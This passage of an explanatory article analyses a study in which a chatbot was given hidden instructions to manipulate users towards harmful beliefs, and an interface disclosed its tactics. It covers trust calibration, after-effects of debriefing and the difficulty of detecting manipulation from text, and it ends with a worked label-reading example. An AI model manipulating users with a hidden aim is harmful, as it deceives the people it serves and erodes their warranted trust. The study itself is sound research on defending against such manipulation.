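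Telling people afterwards that they were manipulated may not undo all of the effects. Once the researchers had told both groups that the chatbot had manipulated them, and what it had been trying to achieve, the people who had used the normal chat were still more willing to act on its advice (3.63 compared with 2.81). This is a reason to warn people during the conversation.

No company could offer the same interface for other companies' chatbots today. In DISARM, the chatbot recorded its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface read this plan, so it didn't have to detect manipulation. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two people labelling 100 replies agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. A company could build such an interface for its own chatbot, but it wouldn't want to if it was paying for the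 manipulation. The chatbot also manipulated people from the start, so the study doesn't show how they would respond to a warning about an adviser that had already earned their trust.

### Calibration or blanket distrust?

For this chatbot, lower trust was better calibrated. It had instructions to push people towards harmful beliefs, so it deserved the lowest possible rating for good intentions. People in the normal chat gave it 5.02, which was far too high, while people with the interface gave it 3.51, which was closer but still too high.

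The ratings for capability are harder to interpret. Both groups used the same model with the same instructions, and the disclosures concerned its tactics and motives, not its abilities. People who saw the disclosures still rated the model a full point less capable. They may have reasoned that an adviser with a harmful aim isn't capable of giving good advice, or they may have come to think worse of the model in every respect.

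Smith and colleagues also asked people about AI assistants in general, before the chat and at the end of the study, and trust fell in both groups. Agreement that assistants give useful and competent advice fell from 5.26 to 5.04 after the normal chat and from 5.22 to 4.84 with the interface. Agreement that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell significantly only with the interface, from 4.61 to 4.18.

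The researchers conclude that exposure to a manipulative chatbot eroded trust in AI generally. But they asked about trust again only after telling all the participants about the manipulation, so learning of it may have caused much or all of the drop. Some loss of trust would be reasonable, since many participants had presumably just learned how easily someone can give a chatbot a hidden aim.

The study can't show whether the interface helps people tell honest chatbots from dishonest ones, because every participant talked to a dishonest one. If half had talked to an honest chatbot, with the same opening notice that it could be manipulative, the researchers could have compared the two groups. If people's trust were calibrated, it would fall for the manipulative chatbot and stay high for the honest one. If it fell equally for both, the interface would have protected people only by making them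 distrust chatbots in general.

Distrusting every reading can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose shoppers need to read 1,000 medicine labels. Honest glasses read 950 of them and get 90% right, while dishonest glasses read the other 50 and get only 20% right. Without glasses, the shoppers would get 60% right. If they believe every reading, they get 865 labels right. If they ignore every reading, they get 600 right. Ignoring the glasses gives them 20 more correct answers where the glasses are dishonest and 285 fewer where they are honest. This would be worthwhile only if an error on a label read by dishonest glasses did more than 14 times as much harm as an error on one read by honest glasses.

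That could happen, because a deceiver would choose labels where a false belief was profitable, and some of those might be dangerous to get wrong. But a shopper who knew which labels were dangerous to get wrong could ask a pharmacist about them and use her glasses for the rest. A blind person might get far fewer than 60% of the labels right alone, and so would lose even more by distrusting honest glasses.
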